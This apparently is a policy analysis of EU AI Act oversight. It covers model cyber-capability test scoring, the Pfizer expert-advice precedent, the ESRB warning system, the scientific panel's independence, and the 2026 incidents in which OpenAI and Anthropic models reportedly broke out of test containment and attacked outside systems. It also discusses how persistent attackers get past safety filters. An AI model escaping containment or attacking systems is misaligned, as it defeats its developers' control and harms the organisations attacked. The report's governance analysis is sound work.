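The company's lawyers would probably question the test conditions first. The company may have counted single tries, whereas the evaluators allowed four tries per run and recorded a success if any of them worked. Both figures could then be right, because a 20% chance on each try gives a 59% chance of at least one success in four (1 − 0.8⁴), if the tries are independent and the networks equally difficult.

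The strength of this defence depends on how the framework defines the tier. If it defines the tier by single tries, the model hasn't reached the tier on the company's own terms. But the Code requires testers to match what real attackers could do, and attackers can try again, so defending the score this way would expose a weakness in the company's definition of the tier.

The company could also cite the European Commission's guidelines, in which the Commission acknowledges that outside evaluators may at first use inconsistent methods. The Commission plans to take this into account in its enforcement. This is a reason for caution about the 40 runs, but it is less persuasive against an official evaluation that used both ways of counting, with published reasons for preferring one. It could even help the company if its 20% figure came from a reputable outside evaluator it had relied on in good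 faith.

A better reply is that customers never get the version the experts tested. Suppose the official evaluators switch the filter on and only 12 of 200 further runs succeed (6%, with an interval of about 3% to 10%). This wouldn't bring the model back below the tier, because the framework defines the tier by what the model can do. But it would matter a great deal for whether the risk is acceptable, since safeguards exist to make a capable model safe enough to sell.

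The company would then have to explain why it thinks a filter is enough, even though it wrote in its framework that a model at this tier should go only to vetted customers. It would also have to deal with persistent attackers. At a 6% success rate per attempt, an attacker who can make 20 independent attempts has a 71% chance of at least one success. If the company reliably suspends an account after three suspicious attempts, that chance falls to 17%, but it rises again if the attacker opens another account. The Code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", so the evaluators should test the filter and the suspensions together. Only the company has records of how often suspended customers return.

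The safeguards may also be the strongest part of a company's case. Mondaq reported that Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model to vetted partners to reduce the risk of misuse and give defenders time to adapt. A high score on an unprotected version of such a model would show little about what an ordinary criminal could do with it, but much about what could happen if someone stole it.

Finally, the company could argue that breaking into a practance network isn't the same as attacking a hospital. Practice networks may have no security staff watching for intruders, and a failed attempt carries no risk of prison. The objection is reasonable, and the Code requires evaluators to consider how well results carry over to the real world. Evaluators could add tests on defended networks, or compare people who use the model with people who don't.

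But the company chose this test for its tier and relied on the 20% score when it decided to sell the model to everyone. If the test is too unrealistic for a 60% score to be alarming, the 20% score shouldn't have reassured the company either.

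## How much weight do expert warnings carry in EU law and practice?

An EU institution may adopt a measure that goes against its scientific advisers' conclusions, but it must give scientific reasons for doing so. The General Court, then the Court of First Instance, set out that rule in 2002 in a case about an antibiotic in animal feed. It is less clear whether the rule helps a panel whose alert the AI Office has closed. The nearest comparison for evidence from practice is the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), set up in 2010 to warn public authorities about dangers to the financial system.

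### The antibiotic ban

For about 30 years, European farmers fed the antibiotic virginiamycin to pigs and poultry to make them grow faster. Doctors didn't prescribe it, but they used or might need others in the same family. Some scientists feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant to the whole family and pass the resistance on to bacteria in people.

Paskalev (2012), in *Taking Reasoning Seriously*, describes how this fear led to a ban. Denmark acted first, in January 1998, under a clause that let a Member State prohibit an authorised product if new information, or a reassessment of existing information, showed a danger. The Commission sent the Danish evidence to its Scientific Committee on Animal Nutrition. In July the committee found no new evidence of resistance passing from animals to people, and said the evidence didn't justify Denmark's immediate action. The Commission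 proposed an EU-wide ban anyway, covering virginiamycin and three other antibiotics, and the Council adopted it in December.

Pfizer was the only company that made virginiamycin, according to the case note *Precautionary Principle*. Pfizer asked the court to annul the ban, mainly because the institutions had gone against their own experts. The court dismissed the application on 11 September 2002 (Times Higher Education, 2002).

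### What reasons the court required

Under *Pfizer Animal Health vs Consejo de la Union Europea* (2002), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (TJUE in Spanish), the institution puts factual questions to an expert committee, which answers with a reasoned analysis. The institution must then check whether that reasoning is complete, consistent and relevant before deciding what to do.

The institution makes the decision because the Commission is accountable to the European Parliament, whereas the experts answer to nobody. In the English version that Paskalev quotes, "scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority".

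An institution that departs from an opinion must give specific reasons, at a scientific level "at least commensurate" with that of the opinion. It can rely on a further opinion from the same committee or on other evidence of at least equal weight. It doesn't have to ask for a second opinion, and if it rejects only part of the first, it can use the rest to defend its decision.

The Council won largely by relying on the rest of the committee's opinion. The committee had shared the general concern about resistance genes building up in farm animals, but thought nobody could fully assess the risk without figures on how often resistance spread from livestock. The Council accepted the concern and acted without waiting for the figures. It also cited a study that Denmark had sent in after the committee reported, and earlier reports by international and national bodies. The court accepted this because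 the precautionary principle allows institutions to act on incomplete science, as long as they have assessed the risk as thoroughly as the circumstances permit.

The court was less persuaded by the Council's argument at the hearing that nothing the committee wrote could influence the Council's position. The Council's own reasons for the ban drew heavily on the committee's analysis.

Judges in such cases look for a manifest error, a misuse of powers or a clear excess of discretion, rather than redoing the science. Because the institutions have this discretion, the court expected them to examine all the relevant evidence carefully and impartially.

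Legal scholars disagree about how demanding this is. Paskalev cites Corkin, who thought the evidential bar so low that institutions could protect most decisions from review, and Chalmers and Fisher, who thought the burden too heavy. Paskalev himself argues that the court left institutions a wide choice of decisions but required rigorous reasoning for whichever one they chose. He also shares the worry that the institutions "effectively never" departed from their advisers again. He was writing in 2012, and practice may have changed since, but the effect is plausible because an official who can agree with an expert committee in one sentence, but needs 50 pages to disagree, has a strong incentive to agree.

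### Does the reasoning carry over to an alert?

An alert differs from the committee's opinion in Pfizer, which gave conclusions in response to the Commission's questions. The panel may send an alert without being asked, and it needs only a reason for suspicion to do so.

The AI Office's position also differs from that of the institutions in Pfizer, which acted even though the experts saw no imminent risk. When the office closes an alert, it does nothing even though the experts are worried. The precautionary principle, which supported the Council's decision in Pfizer, doesn't justify this inaction, but it doesn't compel the office to act either. Paskalev notes that the Commission's own communication on the principle treats precaution as something institutions may choose.

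The AI Office could also close an alert without contradicting the experts. For example, an alert might be based on tests in which a model broke into practice networks. If the AI Office replied that the model's filters stop such attacks, it would be making a scientific claim, and by the Pfizer standard it would need tests at least as good as the panel's. But it could instead accept that the suspicion is reasonable and reply that two other models are more urgent. The Pfizer test compares one scientific assessment with another, so it is of little use in challenging a decision about priorities.

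Denmark's notice to the Commission resembles an alert more closely than the committee's opinion does. Denmark gave the notice unasked and on incomplete evidence. It sent a first report three days before its ban took effect and didn't complete the scientific file until 1 April. According to TJUE, the Commission nevertheless had to examine Denmark's reasons as quickly as possible. Once the Commission decided to start changing the EU rules, it had to carry out its own risk assessment, and flaws in the Danish evidence could not by themselves make the EU-wide ban unlawful.

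So if the Commission repeats the panel's tests properly and then restricts a model, the provider probably can't overturn the restriction just by showing that the original tests were faulty. The rest of the parallel is weaker, because the Commission's duties towards Denmark came from the directive on animal feed. The directive required the Commission to give an opinion on the Danish ban, and to start the amendment procedure if it thought changes were needed to protect health. The rules on alerts require a decision within two weeks, but no opinion.

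The Pfizer standard fits best where the Commission has asked for the advice. The three panel members who advise on measures after an alert are in much the same position as the committee on animal nutrition in that case. Suppose they report that a filter fails under repeated attack, but the Commission considers it sound and accepts the provider's promise to keep using it. The Commission would then need evidence about the filter as good as theirs. The court also held that, where a measure aims to protect health, an institution can depart from scientific advice only for that purpose. If judges applied that to AI safety, the Commission couldn't overrule its advisers to spare a European company or to avoid a trade dispute.

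Enforcing any of this would be hard. Pfizer could go to court because the ban applied to its product. A provider has no reason to challenge the AI Office's decision to close an alert about its model, and the rules on the panel give it no right to sue. A worried citizen or a rival company would struggle to show that the closure affected them directly. A Member State has easier access to the court, but it would first have to learn of the closure and then persuade the judges that closing an alert has legal effects. The judgment therefore gives the AI Office good reason to record carefully why it closed an alert, but probably doesn't oblige it to show that record to the panel.

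### How the ESRB issues a warning

The ESRB's founding law, *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (EUR-Lex, 2010, as amended), gives it two main instruments: warnings, which describe significant risks to the financial system, and recommendations, which also propose a remedy and a timeline. The ESRB can address either one to the EU as a whole, a Member State, a financial supervisor or the European Central Bank (ECB), among others, but it can't order any of them to act.

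The ESRB's General Board, chaired by the President of the ECB, decides whether to issue warnings and recommendations. It has 37 voting members, including a central bank governor or other senior national official from each of the 27 Member States. At least 25 members, or two thirds, must normally be present for a vote. A warning needs a simple majority of those present, so 13 votes can be enough. A recommendation needs two thirds of the votes cast, or 17 if all 25 vote. The ESRB can therefore issue a warning with the support of a smaller share of its members than the AI panel needs for an alert, which always takes 31 votes out of 60.

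The ESRB sends every warning and recommendation in confidence to the European Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the three European financial supervisors. Publishing one requires a separate vote, again with a two-thirds majority, and the ESRB must tell the Council about the publication early enough for the Council to react. The authority concerned may publish a reply.

The duty to "act or explain" applies only to recommendations from the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB). The recipient of a recommendation must report what it has done and "substantiate any inaction". The ESRB informs the Parliament and the Council if it finds that the recipient has neither followed the recommendation nor justified its inaction. If the recommendation was public, the Parliament can also invite the ESRB's Chair to present that finding, and the recipient can ask to take part in the discussion. The ESRB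 also monitors what happens after a warning, but the recipient has no duty to reply.

An alert is more like an ESRB warning than an ESRB recommendation, because the panel has to describe a risk but doesn't have to propose a remedy. This limits the ESRB's use as a model for making the AI Office explain itself, because ESRB warnings don't require their recipients to do so.

### The housing warnings

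The ESRB's best-known warnings concern housing markets, where rising prices and heavy household debt can threaten banks and the wider economy. It published three rounds of these warnings between 2016 and 2022.

| Published | Countries warned | Countries given a recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2016 | Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden, the United Kingdom | None |
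| September 2019 | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Iceland, Norway | Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden |
| February 2022 | Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary, Liechtenstein, Slovakia | Austria, Germany |

The ESRB sent all eight recommendations to countries it had already warned. By February 2022, eight of the 13 countries warned in the first two rounds (62%) had received one. Six of them received theirs almost three years after the warning, and Austria received its recommendation more than five years after.

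The figures show that a warning from the EU's most senior central bankers often didn't resolve the concern, and that the ESRB was willing to follow up with a stronger instrument, a recommendation. The AI panel has no stronger instrument and can only send another alert. The 62% is not a failure rate, however, because a government might have tightened its lending rules after the warning and still seen the risk grow as house prices kept rising. The five countries without a recommendation are not necessarily successes either, since the danger may have passed for other reasons.

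### Comparing the two bodies

| | ESRB warning | ESRB recommendation | Qualified alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who adopts it | A majority of the voting members present | Two thirds of the votes cast | 31 of the panel's 60 members |
| Who receives it | EU bodies, Member States or financial authorities | The same | The AI Office |
| Publicity | By a two-thirds vote | By a two-thirds vote | No specific rule |
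| Duty to respond | None | Report any action and justify inaction | Act or close within two weeks |
| Follow-up | The ESRB monitors it | The ESRB judges the response and reports failures to the Parliament and the Council | Three panel members advise if the AI Office acts |

A government can leave a housing warning unanswered for years, whereas the AI Office is supposed to make a first decision on a panel alert within two weeks. But the panel is in a weaker position if that decision is negative, because nobody is then responsible for checking whether it was sound.

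The most important limit to this comparison is the difference in membership. Many of the people who vote on an ESRB warning run the institutions that have to deal with the risk. A central bank governor who has voted for a warning about mortgages can then press for tighter rules at home. The AI panel's members work at universities and have no similar authority. The ESRB's influence may come more from the governors than from any duty to explain, so imposing the same duty in response to the AI panel's alerts wouldn't necessarily give the panel the same influence.

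The ESRB's scientists have a much smaller role than the AI panel's. Its Advisory Scientific Committee has 15 outside experts, who give advice when the ESRB's Chair or General Board requests it. The committee's chair and two vice-chairs hold only three of the General Board's 37 votes, so the scientists can't issue a warning by themselves, whereas the AI panel can issue a qualified alert on its own.

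The ESRB also has better access to information than the panel, whose requests the AI Office can refuse. National supervisors and EU bodies must give the ESRB what it needs for its work. If it requests supervisory data that isn't in summary form, the relevant European supervisor can ask it to justify the request further. Once it has done so, those holding the data must provide it if they have legal access to it.

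The ESRB usually warns public authorities about a whole market, and it may share confidential information only in a form that doesn't identify individual firms. A qualified alert has to name a single company's model, so publishing one could harm that company far more than a warning about Danish mortgages would harm any Danish bank. Housing risks also build up over years, while an AI model may be out of date before an ESRB-style exchange of letters is over.

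### Should the AI Office have to explain why it closes an alert?

The rules on alerts don't require the AI Office to give reasons for closing one, and there is a respectable case for leaving them that way. The AI Office's safety team is small, and writing to the panel would take its staff away from testing models. Some alerts will be weak even though a majority of the panel supported them. Reasons can also reveal sensitive information. A reply saying that a company is already under investigation could warn the company if it leaked, and one saying that the provider repaired the fault on Tuesday could prompt attackers to look for customers who haven't updated.

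A written explanation can also constrain the AI Office later. If it closes an alert because a provider's filters seem adequate, and the filters fail six months later, the provider's lawyers will want to quote that assessment in any proceedings over a fine. And if the Pfizer judgment did make institutions defer to their advisers, a strict duty to justify refusals might make the AI Office do so too. It would open investigations because that was less work than justifying a refusal, and 31 unelected experts would in effect decide how it used its staff.

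The case for a duty to explain starts from the same concern about democracy. The court let institutions overrule scientists because the institutions are politically accountable. But the Parliament can't hold the Commission to account for closing an alert if it doesn't know why the Commission closed it, and it may not even know that the alert existed.

Published reasons also let other people check a decision. Paskalev describes a genetically modified potato that the EU authorised for cultivation. The European Food Safety Authority had supported it on the grounds that the potato was very unlikely to make bacteria in people resistant to certain antibiotics, and that those antibiotics weren't important in medicine. Then the World Health Organization published a report that classed them as very important. The food authority didn't change its conclusion, but it had to argue that one of its two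 grounds was enough, which damaged its credibility, and five Member States challenged the authorisation in court. Without the published reasons, the new report would have been much harder to use. If the AI Office wrote "we closed this alert because the model can't find new software vulnerabilities", the panel could test that claim again after the next update.

The practical objections are weaker than they look. The ESRB shows that a public body can demand reasons and still keep them confidential. Giving reasons should also take little time, because there will probably be few alerts. Explaining ten closed alerts a year, at two working days each, would take one official 20 days. The fear of excessive deference applies mainly to a duty like the one in Pfizer, which would require a scientific rebuttal as good as the panel's own work. The AI Office couldn't produce such a rebuttal in two weeks,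 and it would be unreasonable to ask for one.

The AI Office could avoid most of these problems by sending the panel a confidential paragraph explaining why it closed an alert. The paragraph would only need to give the reason, such as weak evidence or more urgent work, and the panel would then know whether to run better tests, wait or drop the subject. If the AI Board also received a copy, Member States could notice if "more urgent work" became the usual reason. Article 19 doesn't forbid the AI Office to explain, so it could start with the first alert it closes, without any change in the law.

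## What did the panel do about the loss-of-control incidents of 2026?

The panel held a special meeting about the incidents on 9 October 2026, then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. This was advice for an inquiry the AI Office was already running, not a qualified alert. By 25 November, no alert about either company had become public, and neither had any finding against them.

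### July: the incidents and a call to act early

Two incidents during testing came to light in July. In one, an OpenAI agent, a program that uses AI models to carry out tasks by itself, attacked Hugging Face. The agent ran on two OpenAI models, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*. In the other, three Anthropic models entered the systems of outside organisations. The Commission calls these loss-of-control incidents, a term for cases in which a model acts outside the limits its developer sets.

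The Commission heard about both incidents before the public did. An official told reporters on 31 July that the two companies had informed it privately, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. The official added that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally". It couldn't do so then because its enforcement powers didn't begin until 2 August.

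A group of researchers and civil-society organisations wanted the Commission to use those powers early. Soares reported that they wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Henna Virkkunen, the Executive Vice-President responsible for technology, asking them to act "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the rules would be credible only if the Commission imposed penalties where appropriate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. She wanted the AI Office to concentrate its few enforcement staff on the companies with the most capable models. She thought it could start with cyber risks, but warned against ignoring biological risks and loss of control just because no visible accident had happened yet.

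The letter came at an awkward time for the Commission because OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and President Trump had just accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law. The AI Office still sent its first formal requests within four weeks of gaining the power to do so. By 25 November, almost four months into the period Touzet described, it had not announced any stronger action.

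The letter was not addressed to the panel, which had barely started work. 1848's copy of a late-July Commission press release, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, says the panel had "recently held its first meeting".

### August: two sets of requests

Press reports of the first requests are confusing because many link the July incidents to "more than 30" companies. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) presents the requests to those companies as a response to the summer's incidents. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had to answer questions about safety, security and how they train their models. From these accounts, the Commission seems to have questioned more than 30 companies about rogue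 models.

The panel almost certainly did not act on the incidents. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. Developers of some of the most advanced models received the first, which covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The second covered copyright and training data, and went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training content and had not joined the AI Office's informal compliance talks.

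Virkkunen's own speeches support this account. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 9 October she told the panel the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Five days later, in Dublin, she listed the requests' subjects as security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used, which matches Mondaq's first set. The expected reach of the Code's safety chapter also supports the account. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter expected it to apply to about 5 to 15 providers, so there can hardly be 30 companies with safety duties of that kind.

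The confusion probably began with the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier. TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* quotes him as saying that the requests had gone to more than 30 companies "in two main areas" (translated). A listener could easily conclude that every company had received questions on both areas.

The date of the requests is uncertain too. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak had already reported them on 26 August. The 29th was a Saturday, and Virkkunen wrote about the AI Office's work on LinkedIn that weekend, so Mondaq may have used the date of her post.

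| Requests | Recipients | Subjects | Panel's reported part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August, safety | Providers of the most advanced models | Security, outside evaluation, monitoring of use | None |
| August, copyright | More than 30 companies without a published training summary | Copyright and training data | None |
| Autumn, incidents | OpenAI and Anthropic | Breaches of containment, effects on the EU, changes since | Contributed questions |

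On 1 September, Regnier would not tell reporters whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. He said only that the Commission had recently been in touch with both, including about cybersecurity. They very probably received the safety questions, since a list of the most advanced models would normally include theirs. Two weeks later, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which retells a report by the German outlet Heise, linked the formal requests directly to models that had broken out of their test environments. It also reported that the Commission was building its own secure test environments to examine the most advanced models without relying on what companies told it.

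### October: the special meeting and the questions

According to the European Commission, the panel's meeting on 9 October covered the loss-of-control incidents and two technical subjects. One was the "monitorability" of models, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing and why, for example by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The other was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Both affect whether a company would notice the next escape in time. If a developer can't follow its model's reasoning, it may learn about an attack from the victim. Developers that leave much of their research to AI agents also have more agents to watch.

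Virkkunen opened the meeting by telling the members that the first subject of the requests was security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. On the same day, the headline of cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. Until then the Commission had declined to identify any recipient. Virkkunen also said that the industry's warnings about human extinction might be partly marketing, but that a company that considers its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market.

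On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises the report. The two companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the incidents, but the Office had judged the documents insufficient before sending its requests.

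Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model for compliance if the information it has gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The documents that the companies volunteered don't count as Article 91 information, but their answers to the formal requests do. If those answers are also inadequate, the AI Office will have met the condition for testing the models itself.

The panel's part became public on 25 November. According to the European Commission, the panel had contributed questions to the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic since the meeting of 9 October. This suggests at least two rounds, with general safety questions in August and questions about the incidents in the autumn, although some of the incident questions may have gone out before the panel had added its own. The Commission hasn't identified which questions came from the panel. The requests asked the companies about:

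- all instances in which their models had breached containment;
- whether the incidents had affected the EU;
- what they had changed, as a result, in their risk assessment and in their safety and security practices.

The first question covers much more than the two incidents in the news. A company risks a fine if its answer is incomplete or misleading, so it could disclose escapes that nobody outside the company has heard of. To interpret a count of escapes, the AI Office would also need to know how many tests each company ran and how many of those gave a model any opportunity to get out. Three escapes in 50 tests would be alarming, while three in 500,000 would suggest that containment usually works.

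The question about the EU matters because the Act deals with systemic risks "at Union level". Hugging Face is an American platform, but developers worldwide share models on it, so an attack there can easily affect European users. Finding no effect in Europe would help a company's case only modestly, since the definition of systemic risk also includes reasonably foreseeable harm.

The question about changes is the most useful one for judging a safety framework. Under the Code, a serious incident is one reason for a company to reassess its framework. A company that changed nothing would have to explain why its framework was still sound after an escape it had presumably not planned for, while one that changed a lot would give the AI Office a description of its practices before and after. The Office should be careful not to treat every improvement as an admission of fault, because that would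 give companies a reason to make fewer improvements, or at least to record fewer of them.

It is also unclear whether the panel will see the answers. The Commission describes the requests as the AI Office's own, with contributions from the panel, so a rapporteur's right of access probably doesn't apply. In that case, the panel would see the answers only if the AI Office chose to share them.

### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

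Both incidents happened during tests, and some lawyers doubt that the AI Act applies to a model at that stage. According to Constantin, their main argument is that the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's authority.

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity on AI systems and models before anyone places them on the market. The definition of a general-purpose AI model contains a similar exclusion. On this argument, if the models that escaped had never been placed on the market, they weren't yet general-purpose AI models in the legal sense, so their developers owed no Article 55 duties for them and the AI Office had nothing to enforce.

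The Commission has acted as though the Act does apply. One official said in July that the incidents showed how important it was for developers to have "the necessary monitoring activities" in place. In September a spokesman said it was high time providers put their affairs in order and got their most advanced models under control. In Dublin, Virkkunen said the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps" to make companies follow the Act. These policy statements don't address the lawyers' point about the wording.

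The text of the Act gives the Commission some support for applying it before a model is released. In its answers to common questions about the Act, the Commission tells providers to notify it "when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models". This follows the notification rule in Article 52, so at least one duty can begin before release. Article 55 mentions risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, and the reference to development would have little effect if the Act did not apply before release. The Commission's 2025 guidelines, which do not bind courts, also treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run.

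A lawyer for one of the companies could reply that the duty to notify is a special rule that prepares the authorities for a release and doesn't make the other duties apply before then. The reference to development could also be read more narrowly, as obliging a provider that releases a model to deal with risks created during training, such as hidden flaws in the data, without regulating the training itself. A court may also hesitate to approve a large fine if the company could reasonably have read the Act as exempting what it did.

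The exemption in Article 2(8) doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but that limit probably doesn't apply when a model gets out of the laboratory against its developer's wishes and attacks a real company. The Act uses the phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, in which the developer wants to see how an AI system performs at its intended task.

Whether the exemption applies depends largely on which versions of the models were involved and whether they were available in the EU. The Commission would not answer questions about either, according to etailment. If a company was running a further test on a model it already sold in Europe, the exemption offers little protection, because the test didn't come before the model reached the market. If the company released the model later, it had to account for the risks in its Model Report, and leaving out a known escape would be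 hard to defend. The lawyers' argument is strongest for a model that the company never releases. The wording then favours the company, though it may seem odd that a model too dangerous to release is subject to fewer rules than one the public can use.

The AI Office can avoid part of the dispute by focusing on the companies' practices. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell other models in the EU, and those models need adequate risk assessment and security whatever the status of the models that escaped. An escape is evidence about the people, tests and containment methods behind all of a company's models. The question about what the companies have changed suits this approach because a company can answer it without conceding that the Act covered the test.

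*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), which panel member Herbosch wrote with Hannes Bastians, concludes that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but may not require reports of future incidents. OpenAI had told the AI Office about the incident. The article appeared ten days after the special meeting, but it doesn't represent the panel's view because members serve in a personal capacity.

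The gap that Herbosch and Bastians warn about would be serious for the panel. The Code asks signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. But if a future incident involved only an unreleased model, the company could argue that neither the Act nor the Code required it to report anything. The AI Office would then learn of the incident only if the company volunteered the information or a whistleblower or the victim came forward. The panel's experts would be even worse off, because they can't run their own tests on a model they can't buy access to.

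### November: the AI Board and the panel

The AI Board met on 18 November and reviewed recent developments in AI, including capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting*. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, presented the panel and discussed how the Board, the panel and the Advisory Forum could work together. The Commission's summary mentions no alert or model evaluation. The Commission has to inform the Board before acting on an alert. The meeting would have been a convenient time to do so, but the Act doesn't require the Commission to wait for a meeting.

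The Board expects to meet next in early March 2027. The date could matter for OpenAI and Anthropic, because the AI Office must consult the Board before it evaluates a model. If the companies' answers are poor, the Office will have to consult the Member States between meetings or wait several months.

On 23 November the panel held its second regular meeting, the first that members could attend in person. In the morning the AI Office told them about its first enforcement actions and the priorities it needed scientific help with. It also invited them to suggest topics for future work to discuss with the Office. In the afternoon they discussed the scope of their initial work in five areas: evaluations; cyber risk; harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and loss of control.

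Almost six months after their appointment, the 60 experts were still deciding what their first work on loss of control should cover. This was slow compared with the pace of the incidents, but not unusual for a part-time committee whose members live in many countries. It also suggests that they were not close to voting on an alert. Members need no permission to start preparing one, so a small group could have been doing so separately, but there is no public sign of that.

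### What could an alert have added?

Contributing questions is much easier for the panel than issuing an alert. Members don't have to show that a model poses a concrete risk, and nothing in the Commission's account suggests that 31 of them had to agree on the questions. The AI Office gets their expertise while it is still gathering facts, when a good question may be more useful than a formal accusation. But the Office decides which questions to send, and outsiders wouldn't know if it deleted one the experts had proposed, such as a question about the number of tests.

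If the panel had adopted a complete alert on 9 October, the AI Office would have had until 23 October to either launch a measure or close the alert. This would have changed little, because the Office was already asking both companies for information and could have met the deadline by sending the same questions.

More importantly, an alert about a concrete risk would have given the AI Office a reasoned case, backed by at least 31 experts, for evaluating these particular models without waiting for the companies' answers. If the Office had acted on the alert, the panel would also have been guaranteed a role in the follow-up, whereas at present the Office can stop asking for the panel's help at any time.

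An alert would also have put the panel's opinion of the incidents in writing. The Commission's November account lists the subjects of the questions but doesn't give that opinion. In an alert, the panel could have explained, for example, why an escape during a test makes it more likely that a model on sale will do something similar, and which safeguards it considered inadequate. The Commission could still have disagreed, but the panel's reasoning would have been on record.

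It is doubtful that the panel could have written such an alert in October, since most of its evidence would have been the companies' own accounts of models under test. The research exemption would also have been an obstacle. If a model in testing isn't a general-purpose AI model, the panel can't issue an alert about it, and the AI Office can't enforce Article 55 against its developer. The panel would have had to base its case on a version already on the EU market.

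That case would need to show that the released version can do what the escaped model did, and that its safeguards wouldn't prevent this. Panel members can at least partly test the first point with ordinary customer access. For the second, they would want the companies' own lists of containment failures and the changes made afterwards, the same information sought in the autumn requests. The AI Office could help a future alert most by letting a rapporteur read the replies.

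## Is the panel independent of the companies and of the Commission?

The rules make the panel more independent of AI companies than of the Commission. Members cannot work for a provider, though they can probably work for an organisation that a provider pays. The Commission chooses the members, provides their Secretariat and pays them only for work that the AI Office has requested, but it has no say in how they vote on an alert.

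### Jobs and contracts with AI companies

Article 10 of the European Commission's rules on the panel requires members to be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. During their term, they may not be employed by a provider or have a contractual relationship with one "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". Without that qualification, the rule would prohibit members from paying for a chatbot subscription, since that involves a contract with a provider.

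The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) omits the Regulation's qualification. It required candidates to have no job or contract with a provider from the day they applied. Read literally, this would stop a member from buying the ordinary customer access she needs to test a model. The Regulation is the binding text, so its milder wording should prevail.

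The ban on employment extends to providers of any AI system, which may include a university that releases an AI tool under its own name. The Commission presumably didn't mean to exclude such a university's professors, since it appointed mostly academics to the panel.

The ban has no cooling-off period before or after a member's term. A person who left an AI company the day before applying could join the panel, and a member can join a company the day after her term ends. She would still have to keep the panel's secrets under Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

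Members must also declare interests that the ban doesn't cover. The European Commission's form asks about jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts and research support over the past five years. It also asks about patents, current shareholdings above a set value, and the interests of spouses, children and parents. Commission officials decide whether a declared interest could compromise the member's independence, or could reasonably appear to. If so, they can reject the candidate, keep the member out of certain meetings or drafting work, or require the member to abstain from a vote.

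### Members whose employers test models

Suppose a researcher on the panel works for a nonprofit that earns 40% of its income by testing one company's models. The testing contract is between the nonprofit and the company, so she is neither the company's employee nor a party to the contract. She could argue that Article 10 doesn't apply to her.

The rule probably doesn't bar the researcher, because where the article sets out what independence requires, it mentions only the expert's own job and contracts. It probably would bar her if she tested the models as a freelance consultant. A critic could still argue that a salary paid largely out of a company's fees breaches the general duty of independence at the start of the article, whoever signed the contract.

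Her employer's contract might make her hesitate to support an alert about the client, or make her too quick to support one about the client's main rival. She might also know something alarming about the client's model and be unable to tell the panel, because testers often sign confidentiality agreements. But testers also know more than almost anyone else about how models fail.

Zenner accepted this trade-off before the Commission made its choice. He wrote that the best people in the field often have links with industry, including research grants and contracts for adversarial testing, and that this need not be a problem if enough members have no such links and the panel is impartial as a group. That is sensible for a vote of 60 people, but less so for a team of a rapporteur and two contributors, where one member with a commercial interest makes up a third of the group.

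The AI Office seems to want a wider test for the outside evaluators that companies use. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should be free from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence". At a workshop in July 2026, the Office proposed scoring evaluators on independence and qualifications, though it says its views may still change. An organisation that depends on one client for 40% of its income might score badly on financial independence, while its employee could remain on the panel. The Office could reasonably ask the same questions about panel members' employers when deciding who should work on a particular company's model.

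The European Commission publishes the members' 60 declarations, but there is no official count of members whose employers test models for developers.

The form would also make a reliable count difficult. Members state on it whether their research organisation has received "support", such as grants, sponsorships or non-monetary help. Free access to a model would fit that description, but a fee for a completed test might not. A count based on the answers could therefore miss paid testers and include university departments that had a company grant for something else.

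ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, says ten of the panel's members belong to it. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS, 2026) announced that one of its research scientists, Mantas Mazeika, had been appointed to the panel. These affiliations alone don't show a conflict of interest.

### What the Commission controls

The European Commission's rules divide the main decisions about the panel as follows:

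| Decision | Commission's part | Panel's part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Membership | Selects, renews and may dismiss members | None |
| Chair and Vice-Chair | Appoints them | Recommends them by majority |
| Secretariat | The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre provide it | None |
| Rules of procedure | The Secretariat proposes them and must agree to them | Adopts them by majority |
| Conflicts of interest | The Secretariat identifies and manages them | Members declare their interests |
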